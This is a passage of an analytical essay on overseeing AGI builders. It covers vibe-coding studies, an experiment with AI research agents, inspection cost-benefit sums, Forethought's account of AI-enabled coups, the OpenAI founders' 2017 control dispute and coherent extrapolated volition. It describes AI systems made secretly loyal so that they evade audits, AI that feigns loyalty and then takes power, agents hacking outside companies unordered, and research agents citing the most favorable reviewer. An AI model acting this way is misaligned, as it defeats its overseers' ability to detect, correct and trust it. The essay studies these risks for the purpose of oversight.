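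Suppose Karnofsky is right and skill barely helps, so that the chance of an accident falls only from 100 percent to 90 percent as s goes from 0 to 1. The overall chance is then s × (1 − 0.1s), which rises with skill to 90 percent for a perfect expert. In that case overseers should watch the most skilled builders first, and Quirrell would be roughly right about where to look, though this reason does not appear in the comment.

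Nobody has measured s for a real builder, but present-day builders are presumably all nearer to 0 than to 1. For builders near 0, the two versions give almost the same result, and in both, more skill means more danger.

### What AI tools can do for a beginner

Since 2011 a great deal of technical skill has become available as software. In vibe coding, a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who used Google's tool to make an app for managing school trips, which had been a problem for her and her colleagues at work. She wrote a specification, had the tool build the app, tested it and got the bugs fixed, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, but the study concludes that non-programmers can now get the apps they need without expert help. This is a single successful case, and a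 school-trip app is very different from a neural network, but in 2011 a person who couldn't program would have had to hire someone to make the app.

The person who wanted an app can test it fairly easily, because she can see whether the trips appear on the screen. Faults that don't show up in use are harder for her to find. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided into non-coders, novices and professional developers. The three groups described the quality of their code in broadly similar ways. Beginners may get code as good as the professionals' code, or they may be unable to see what is wrong with it, and a survey of opinions can't distinguish the two. The study leans towards the second explanation and concludes that the tools have spread the ability to make software more widely than the ability to judge it.

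Other research supports the same conclusion. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, draws on studies including one in which novices who vibe coded created more reviewing work for the maintainers of software projects, and another in which achievement in computer science and skill in writing both predicted who vibe coded well.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on AI research itself. It describes a test of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and using the web as they go. The agents were given the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and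 the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for renting graphics chips. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The two papers got a 2 and a 1.

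The engineering went far better than the grades suggest. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found and fixed the fault. The only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them, which the researchers patched. This surprised the forecasters, because 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

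The agents lacked judgement. Both began with sensible ideas, much like the ones the human authors had started from, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One tried a few ways of reading a signal from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

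A builder with no training in research might well have accepted that conclusion, because it came in a finished paper with working code and hundreds of experiments behind it. The agents' own automated reviewer assessed the drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continued in the same direction. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Someone who can't judge the work has no good way to choose between reviewers, and would be tempted to believe the more favorable one.

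The study covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when tested on one of the papers, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, and the weakness in judgement may not last as long as the weakness in programming did.

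Original research may also be the wrong thing to test if the concern is a small builder who copies others' work. Such a builder can start from open weights and a published method, and then needs mostly engineering. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that a computer can check. They list several experiments in which AI agents have beaten human experts at improving such scores, including one on improving the training of a model about the size of GPT-2.

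So the tools seem to help an unskilled person build a system more than they help that person judge it. In the toy calculation above, the chance of finishing rises, while the chance of an accident in a finished system stays about the same. A beginner who would once have failed harmlessly therefore moves towards the middle of the range.

### When a check is worth its cost

Quirrell's conclusion is easier to defend with a different argument. Outside checks cost money, take up the time of scarce experts and slow down people who have done nothing wrong. Nearly every small project to build AGI will fail whether or not anyone watches it. Karnofsky thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, though any effect it did have would probably be bad. On this view, an unskilled builder could still do harm, but inspecting one is a poor use of an inspector's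 time.

The claim comes down to a comparison. Oversight of a project is worthwhile when

p × r × H > c

where p is the chance that the project produces a dangerous system, r is how much oversight would lower the chance of catastrophe if it did, H is the harm that a catastrophe would do, and c is the cost of the oversight. The table works this out for two invented projects. All the figures are illustrative, including the harm, which is very roughly a decade of the world's economic output.

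| | Unskilled hobbyist | Well-funded small team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous system (p) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reduction in risk (r) | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Harm (H) | $1,000 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| Expected benefit (p × r × H) | $10,000 | $5 billion |
| Cost of a full inspection (c) | $300,000 | $10 million |

Inspecting the hobbyist costs 30 times as much as the benefit it brings. For the team, the benefit is 500 times the cost, so inspection would be worthwhile even if the figures had large errors.

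The hobbyist's result is much less secure. Someone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent might estimate the harm as a thousand times larger. The benefit of inspecting the hobbyist would then be 10 million dollars, which easily justifies the inspection. With a large enough H, inspecting any project would be justified, even one run by a child with a laptop.

Karnofsky objected to the same reasoning when supporters of the institute told him that, given the stakes, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that the expected value favours paying, however little you believe him. The institute's most prominent people agreed with him that the argument fails. But anyone who rejects a tiny chance as a reason to fund a builder,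 including the institute's critics, should also reject it as a reason to inspect one. They should want some evidence that p is more than a guess.

People are likely to overestimate an organisation's chances of success because, as Karnofsky warned, they tend to think of organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that succeeded. The opposite mistake is also common, and a commenter under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* cautioned against treating a claim as improbable because its consequences would be large. The same commenter recommended looking at easily obtained evidence, where it exists, before deciding on anything expensive.

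That advice works well for oversight. Suppose there are 100,000 hobbyists like the one in the table. Full inspections would cost 30 billion dollars for an expected benefit of 1 billion. But the risk might be concentrated in a few serious projects. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 each have a chance of 1 in a million and the rest have none, which gives the same average of 1 in a billion. A quick look at everyone, at 500 dollars each, would cost 50 million dollars. If overseers identified the right 100 this way, inspecting those in full would cost another 30 million. They would then get the whole benefit of 1 billion dollars for 80 million. Even if they missed half of the serious projects, the benefit would still far exceed the cost.

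The reduction in risk, r, also depends on the builder's skill. An expert's remaining mistakes are the ones that other experts find hard to see, whereas a beginner's may be obvious to any competent visitor. An hour of an inspector's time could therefore prevent more harm at an amateur project that has somehow got far than at a professional one. (r can also be negative, for instance if the inspection tells thieves that there is something worth stealing, and then no value of p makes it worthwhile.)

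In a quick look of this kind, it would be more useful to ask what the project can spend, which models it starts from, and who on the staff would recognise a bad result than to ask whether the founder can program. In 2011 the question was whether the founder could program, and even the people in the thread disagreed about the answer. A founder who has never written code can now rent chips, download a capable model and leave the engineering to agents.

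## The argument from unchecked power

A builder who makes no mistakes still ends up with whatever power his AGI confers. Many people who want outside oversight worry about this more than about incompetence. Their argument has four premises:

1. AGI would give great power to whoever controls it.
2. One person or a small group could have that control alone.
3. Great power without a check is dangerous, or is illegitimate even if its holder never abuses it.
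4. Once somebody has such power, nobody else can impose a check on it.

If all four claims are true, outsiders need a check in place before the AGI exists. This doesn't determine who the outsiders should be, and an overseer who could take control of the system would have the same power as the builder.

The deadline comes from the fourth premise. Governments often regulate a company long after it has become powerful, and can still break it up, because the company has no army. Oversight can come too late only if the holder gains a decisive advantage, which is a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he had world domination in mind. The advantage is relative to rivals, so a system that could have conquered the world of 2010 gives its owner no decisive advantage if ten rivals have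 similar systems. The lead also has to last long enough for the holder to use it.

Seizing one country takes much less. The plotters have to beat only the opposition inside that country, and only until everyone else gives in.

### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research nonprofit Forethought, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. It starts from the premise that every ruler depends on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Someone planning a coup has to win over enough soldiers, and each soldier wants to know what the others will do before committing. Military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there mostly stay loyal to the institutions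 and expect their colleagues to do the same.

AI labour could remove this dependence. Machines that obeyed a leader could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers without having to be won over. He could even replace the allies who had helped him into power. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because the regime would no longer need the strikers. Hibbard had already made the central point in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which predicted that intelligent weapons would let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers.

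Forethought's argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, which would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and would also control robots. If such systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain does, an AI company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person in a full-time job, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people, compared with a human workforce of fewer than 4 billion.

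This estimate depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. At a hundredth of the brain's efficiency, the same computers would do the work of 50 million to 500 million people. That is still many more people than any army employs, but far fewer than work in the rest of the world.

### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is that institutions will replace their staff with AI systems loyal to the person at the top. This could happen without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a laboratory builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but the managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. In another, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head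 of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict.

Better rules would help, but some are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, courts, ministers and generals may disagree about what the law is, and a robot has to obey someone or do nothing. Current military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge what is legal. A robot that could resist a coup would sometimes have to refuse orders that a general insists are legal, so generals may be reluctant to buy one.

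A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The system would do its official job well until that person or group called on it. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI project is the person most likely to arrange this. Today he would need many engineers, and any of them might reveal the plan. If AI systems did the engineering, he could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors, including systems that an army later buys. By then an inspection might come too late, because the system would already be trying to pass it.

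Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it, but Forethought considers the deception in present systems basic and easy to discover. Finding a secret loyalty might not be inherently harder than inserting one. However, auditors may be at a disadvantage if they have weaker AI than the laboratory or cannot see the training data and the inside of the model.

Exclusive access means a few people have capabilities nobody else has. This is dangerous even if no government or army has deployed AI, since the group could use its systems to hack an army's equipment or to design and build weapons. Forethought expects rising costs, faster progress at the leading project and government centralisation to reduce the number of projects at the frontier. It also expects fewer people inside each project to be able to use the best models, because security rules would shut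 out most employees and AI would replace many of the researchers. A chief executive might exempt himself from the rules and could direct more of the computing power to his own work.

The three risk factors reinforce one another. Forethought describes a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who in 2030 heads a single US government project to build superintelligence. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears what the Pentagon might do with the technology, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House. He apparently has no plan to take power at first, and he acts partly because he trusts himself more than he trusts the generals.

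Any of this could happen whether or not the systems were aligned. If they only pretended to be loyal, the coup could succeed and they could then take power from its leader.

### What this means for a lone builder

Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They already hold positions that would let them put AI into an army or a government, or keep the best AI for themselves.

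A lone builder has no staff or soldiers to replace with AI, so he could exploit a secret loyalty in his system only if some larger institution adopted it. He might achieve this by releasing a good open-weight model. If thousands of organisations built on it, the hidden loyalty could spread to places he could not reach himself. Armies would presumably be slow to trust a stranger's model, but their contractors might be less careful.

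That leaves exclusive access, for which he would have to be ahead of everyone else. Suppose he has a ten-thousandth of a large company's chips. On Forethought's assumptions, he would still command the equivalent of 500,000 to 5 million workers. That is cause for alarm, but if the company also has AGI, its AI workforce is 10,000 times larger. He gets a decisive advantage only if he has AGI first and can turn it into power before the company catches up.

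For someone working from home, the second premise depends on something like the picture Yudkowsky gave in 2008, in which a few insights let one small project race ahead. It requires much less for an inner circle, which already has the computers and the customers. A company like Safe Superintelligence falls somewhere between. If it made the crucial discovery, investors and governments would probably hurry to give it computing power, and its founders' control over the result would depend on what they had agreed to beforehand.

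### Danger and domination

The third premise combines two reasons that people often fail to distinguish. One concerns consequences, since people with unchecked power tend to abuse it, and with AGI the abuse could be extreme and permanent. Forethought warns of atrocities, and of rulers who use AI to preserve their goals long into the future.

On this view a trustworthy builder is a partial answer, but he has to stay trustworthy, and so do his successors. Suppose each holder of the power has a 10 percent chance of becoming a tyrant. Over five successive holders, the chance of at least one tyrant is:

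1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

The 10 percent figure is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that power passes to successors as it usually does. If an AI instead enforced the first holder's wishes forever, everything would depend on that person.

The other reason is one of principle. Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree when somebody else can interfere arbitrarily in his choices, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave lives as he likes only because the master allows it, and he has good reason to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this relation domination. A police officer can also stop people from doing what they want, but unlike the master, the officer is controlled by laws and courts that the public can contest.

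If the head of a laboratory gained a decisive advantage, cured most diseases and otherwise left everybody alone, he would still be everyone's master on Pettit's view, though someone who cares only about consequences might be delighted. Showing that he is a good man, or that he has appointed good advisers, wouldn't help much, because the public would still have no control over what he does.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that Pettit sets a standard that cannot be met. Any large enough crowd could band together and interfere with any one person, so everyone is always at somebody's mercy. Pettit's defenders answer that strangers who have not organised themselves do not yet have that power. Whichever side is right, the dispute does not give much reassurance about AGI, because the owner of a loyal AI workforce would have the strength of a crowd without having to organise one.

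A more practical weakness of the objection from domination is that it doesn't establish how much we should sacrifice to avoid domination. Plenty of people would accept a kind master in exchange for a cure for cancer, and nearly everyone would prefer one to human extinction. The case for oversight is strongest when a check on the builder would require little sacrifice and would reduce both abuse and domination.

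Hibbard traced a long movement from Thomas Hobbes's social contract, which gave rulers and subjects different rights, towards one in which everyone has the same rights and people hold special powers only through temporary offices. He thought this trend depended partly on human beings having roughly equal intelligence, and that very intelligent machines would end that equality. A person can know about 200 others well, he noted, but a sufficiently intelligent machine could know everybody in the world, which would give it great power to predict and manipulate politics. He warned that machines might come to rule the world, more likely on behalf of a human elite than for themselves.

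He wanted a democratic movement to regulate the values of such machines, so that they would serve everyone's long-term happiness and prioritize the least happy. He also wanted the public to fund the regulated projects, to help them outcompete any illegal ones. He rejected a ban because he expected AI to become easier to build in secret and thought regulated machines would be good at detecting unregulated ones.

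Hibbard's account of history is open to question, because kings and slave-owners dominated people as intelligent as themselves for thousands of years. Rough equality did not stop them, but it meant that they needed followers and could be killed by almost anyone, a weakness that Hobbes stressed. The two arguments are therefore closer than they look, since Forethought also fears that rulers will no longer depend on followers. Hibbard's remedy falls short of what Pettit would require if the machines simply make everyone happy. It comes closer if the public can keep changing the machines' values, and Hibbard did insist that a political process must settle those values.

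### What OpenAI's founders wrote in 2017

Worry about one person controlling AGI helped to create OpenAI. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders believed no single person should be in charge of AGI. Their early plans still relied on a very small group. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires decide what that meant when it was unclear (*OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation of emails from the court file).

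By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they began negotiating to form a for-profit company. Musk set out terms for its board in an email of 13 September. Investors would appoint four directors, and the other founders would have three seats. Musk would be by far the largest investor, so he would start with control, but he promised that this "will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He wrote that if everyone else the founders had invited onto the board was truly against them, the founders should probably lose.

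But adding or removing a director would take the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors, including two of Musk's own appointees, could therefore block a change. The terms gave him a way to keep control for as long as he liked, whatever he intended at the time.

A week later Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him, and they feared he would keep it as AGI approached. They reminded him of his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that worry, and thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become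 a dictator if he chose.

They also disagreed with Musk about what would restrain him. He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that the company would matter much more than any individual in it once it was on track to AGI. This is close to Forethought's mechanism, but here the founders are the people a leader would no longer need.

The email is good evidence of how weak an inside check can be. Its writers admitted that they had avoided raising their concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners, and that the prospect of money had made them less careful about control. They had been about to make their final commitment, but they refused in the end, so the check worked. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he left the board in February 2018.

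The same email questioned Altman's changing reasons for wanting to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. He got the job, and in 2023 the board dismissed him over concerns about his leadership. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recalls that he returned within days and new directors took over. Most of the staff had threatened to leave unless he came back. Their ability to leave gave them great power, which they used to support the chief executive against the directors who were supposed to check him.

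OpenAI (2024) published the 2017 emails while Musk was suing it, and chose which ones to include. "Honest Thoughts" is also an exhibit in the case. A reader of the compilation noticed that one sentence about a non-solicitation agreement differs slightly between the two versions, but the difference does not affect the passage about control.

The litigation has not settled who was right. Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the nonprofit's mission. At the trial in spring 2026, each side accused the other of having wanted control of AGI, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Altman testified that the founders had once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and died, and that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much but might pass it on to his children.

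On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, the verdict form had jurors stop after that finding, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk has promised to appeal, but the commentary, which covers events up to August 2026, records no notice of appeal on these claims. The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute. No court has ruled on whether the fears in the founders' emails were justified.

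### Would rivals or the state prevent it?

If several companies have similar systems, none of them can overcome all the others. The field looks crowded now, with followers such as Moonshot close behind the leaders. Mondaq reports that the judge in Musk's case expressed doubts about his antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI. Forethought expected the number of frontier projects to fall, but there is no clear sign of that so far.

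Forethought replies that a small lead could become a large one once AI automates AI research. Suppose one company is four months ahead and progress speeds up tenfold for everyone. Its lead is then worth 40 months of progress at the old pace. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk's side, similarly told the jury that he expected the first company to develop AGI to have a very big advantage and an increasingly large lead.

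But in this example the rivals are still only four months behind on the calendar, so the leader has four months to turn better research into power over people who have armies. Some steps, such as building factories, may not speed up much. The leader could try to slow its rivals by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions or sabotaging their work. How long the lead lasts therefore matters as much as its size, and there is little current evidence about either.

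Rivals also offer less protection than the objection suggests. To check the leading company, they would have to know what it was doing, and its most dangerous systems would probably be secret. A company that had no hope of dominating the world might still help its country's head of government dominate that country. Even if five companies did hold one another in check, a small group inside each would have great power, and the public might control none of them.

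The other objection is that an existing state would crush any small group that tried to take over. The state has soldiers and police, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity. Raising a private army is slow, takes many people and is almost impossible to hide. Forethought answers that AI could design weapons and robots could build them, without human workers who might report it. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so hackers might need to seize only some of an army's robots and disable the rest. Many of those robots might share the same flaws if a single company's AI had designed them.

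The state is still a very strong defence against lone builders. In Forethought's own scenario of a secret build-up, only a few people give the orders, but the company has raised trillions of dollars and owns a huge base of factories and robots before it makes its army of tiny drones. Hibbard also hoped for some warning, because he thought a superintelligence would have to learn from long contact with the human world, which would be hard to conceal.

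An inner circle is harder for the state to deal with, especially if the state depends on the circle's systems for defence. The objection fails altogether if the person is a head of state or a general, because he would be using the state's own forces. A state can crush only the projects it knows about, so anyone who makes this objection already accepts that somebody should be looking for them.

### Evidence from 2026

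The scenarios assume AI that can replace skilled people and will do what its owner wants. The systems of 2026 fall short on both counts. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but showed poor judgement, and OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July without anyone ordering them to. A leader who relied on such systems for a coup would be taking a considerable risk. These failures weaken the case that a perfectly loyal AI workforce is close, but they don't make the systems safe.

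Exclusive access has become more realistic. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. It limited access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the members of Project Glasswing. Those members included organisations such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, which could use the model to repair their defences. This head start for defenders probably made it harder to stage a coup by hacking, but one company decided, by its own criteria, whose systems would get that protection first.

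Other developers will presumably reach the same level of skill, and open-weight models may follow. A small group outside any laboratory could then do things that once took a large team of experts, such as shutting down communications during a disputed election. That might be enough to decide who wins the dispute. To rule afterwards, the group would still need soldiers and officials willing to obey it, or machines to replace them.

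## What the builders might want

What a small group does with such power depends on what its members want. The goals that people have feared or hoped to find in a builder are mostly of four kinds:

1. Personal rule or gain. The builder wants to govern, to get rich or to beat somebody.
2. A creed. He wants everyone to live by his religion, ideology or moral theory, whether or not they would choose it.
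3. Benevolence shaped by narrow values. He wants other people to do well, but judges this by what he and his friends care about.
4. A procedure meant to serve everyone. He leaves the goals open and has the AI work out what people want.

A builder can have several of these goals at once and may not know which is strongest. Creeds and narrow benevolence are especially easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the builder would do if his plan made people miserable. A believer would carry on because he thinks people ought to live that way regardless, while a benevolent builder would stop if he noticed in time.

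A builder might treat other people unfairly without noticing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the example of someone who has an AI provide everybody with a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat. This is unselfish but unfair to everyone who doesn't want one. Altman's 2015 proposal that he and four technology billionaires should decide what the good of the world meant carried a similar risk, even if all five meant well.

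### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known goal of the fourth kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the aim of the Friendly AI that the Singularity Institute then hoped to build.

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means predicting what a person would want after changes such as learning the facts, though some of the changes go well beyond that. For example, Fred might want to kill his neighbour Steve out of hatred while sincerely believing that hatred never justifies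 killing. The AI would then disregard the wish, because Fred would reject it if he were more like the person he wants to be.

Yudkowsky tried to measure three ways the predictions can go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. Each should reduce a wish's influence, and should weaken a demand for action faster than an objection to action.

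The AI then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. A clear, strong wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 percent, so this isn't a majority vote. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would agree on not being turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them.

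CEV is only a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wish were for a different system or no system, the AI would replace itself or shut down. Within days, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about fixing his rules of influence at the start, because they might make it too hard for people to choose better ones.

A builder with strong beliefs might agree to outside oversight because he would want the same of a builder with opposing beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant enough to build an aligned AI and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might accept is to look beyond his present opinions and to include the whole world, and they realise that he would want them to do the same. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he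 would give them. He calls the programmers of a Friendly AI "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

The argument works only on a builder who doubts himself. It wouldn't persuade Dennis, another character Yudkowsky invents, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. CEV therefore doesn't restrain a confident zealot, though it gives a cautious one a way to avoid imposing his creed.

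Yudkowsky's plan could also go badly even if everybody followed it honestly. He considered the possibility that 80 percent of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and would vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

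He did consider appointing a Last Judge, one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A judge might catch a disastrous error, but might also reject a good future for being strange. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the result, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle.

The method of combining wishes can be dangerous too. An addition to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with a flaw in one candidate, a bargaining procedure in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1 percent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For an ordinary person, the value of letting the talks fail is then:

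0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so ordinary people would do better to give the 1 percent all the world's resources in return for being left unharmed. Yudkowsky agreed and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such problems, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

CEV also faces a political objection, similar to Hibbard's complaint that the institute's plans left out the political process. Nobody votes on a CEV, at least at first. Yudkowsky thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He expected direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their considered wishes. Until then, people could not contest what the AI did in their name, which Pettit would presumably call domination.

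Arbital no longer recommends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal of a first AGI, because it is too hard to get right. It instead recommends a limited task for the first system, with CEV as a possible goal for the second. This is sensible engineering, but for a while the builder would control a very powerful system, and humanity would have only the builder's promise to hand over the decision later.

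### Humanity, or the people in the room

*The Need for Human Friendliness*, a LessWrong post, points out that a dishonest builder could alter a few key bits at the last moment so that the AI served the "CEV of humans in room" instead of the CEV of humans in the world. Nearly all the work would be the same either way. He could publish the theory, welcome criticism of it, and behave impeccably for years, because he would need the whole theory himself.

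A builder could also narrow the group openly, and may have respectable reasons. Arbital argues that a CEV should leave out animals, even if they matter, because if we ought to consult them, our own extrapolated wishes will tell the AI to do so. The project's contributors could leave out everyone else on the same grounds, reasoning that if it is right to include the rest of humanity, the contributors' own extrapolated wishes will include them.

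Arbital answers that living people can protest and withdraw their support, and that excluding them would be a jerk's choice. But as a concession to the contributors, it proposes that the AI first extrapolate everyone's wishes, then use the extrapolated wishes of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each had contributed, to approve or reject the result. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of humanity that would ignore everybody else's welfare if they had unchecked power. That version would need the same approval, and if it was rejected too, the AI would shut down.

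In 2004 the programmers were to have no special vote, although they could still switch the AI off before the final step. Under this scheme, the people who built and paid for the system have a formal veto over the rest of humanity. They can't use it to steer the outcome, but it is still a power that nobody gave them.

Equal votes don't satisfy everyone either. A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that they would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes them a poor way to avoid conflict with those people. A rich person might want votes weighted by present influence, and an old-fashioned person might want to count everyone who has ever lived. An autistic commenter on *The Need for Human Friendliness* feared that the wishes of a mostly non-autistic humanity would leave no room for minds like theirs. Up to 1,000 dollars in donations to MIRI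 depended on MIRI's answer to this concern, and a later reader asked whether it had ever given one.

### The one-in-five estimate

*The Need for Human Friendliness* imagines that MIRI succeeds completely, and that a year and a half later Yudkowsky turns out to be god-emperor of everything. The post puts the chance of something like this at about 15 percent, given such a success. It supports the figure with an estimate of the chance that an apparently altruistic builder is deceiving everyone:

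1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

The factor of 1 is there because nobody can see what another person is thinking. The other factors are rough estimates of the chances that a person is selfish, that a selfish person would gain more support by seeming altruistic, and that he could pretend well enough. The post's author admits in a footnote to probably having picked the numbers largely to justify the 15 percent.

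The sum is therefore no evidence for the 15 percent, though it does help to show what such a guess depends on. It also needs a correction. The product is the share of all people who are selfish and pass for altruists, but outsiders want to know what share of apparent altruists are frauds. If every unselfish person also seems altruistic, the post's own numbers give:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

The table shows what happens when the factors change. The first row has the post's numbers, and the others are illustrations.

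| Selfish | Would pretend | Could succeed | Product | Frauds among apparent altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 74% |

The share of selfish people is the most important factor and also the vaguest. Many selfish people want a comfortable life and would find governing the world a nuisance. If only one in ten of them wanted to rule, the product would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. But people who want power are probably more likely than average to start an AGI project, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is much more attractive to them than a poor charity was.

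The factors may not be independent either, although the post treats them as reasonably so. Someone who has wanted power for decades has had that long to practise hiding it. A commenter suggested that after so long the pretence might become real. The author replied that a determined person could guard against this by telling himself, with every good deed, that it was for his ultimate goal.

### Would a selfish builder favour himself?

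In a LessWrong thread from December 2010, one participant argued that a builder's selfishness hardly matters, because even a purely selfish builder should build a Friendly AI that treats everyone equally. Such an AI would already give him almost anything he could want. A clause in his own favour would gain him little, and somebody might discover it or it might introduce a bug.

The argument depends on how much more the builder wants. Let q be the chance that a fair AI works, and d the extra chance of failure that comes from adding the clause. Let g be how much better the biased outcome is for him, as a fraction of the fair one's value. If failure is worth nothing to him, he gains by adding the clause when:

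(q − d)(1 + g) > q

Suppose q is 50 percent and d is 1 percentage point. He then gains only if g is more than about 2 percent. A man who wants health, comfort and a very long life would get nearly all of that from the fair outcome, so he might well leave the clause out. But if ruling would make the future twice as good for him, g is 1, and he would accept any d below 25 percentage points. He would be willing to cut the chance of success almost in half.

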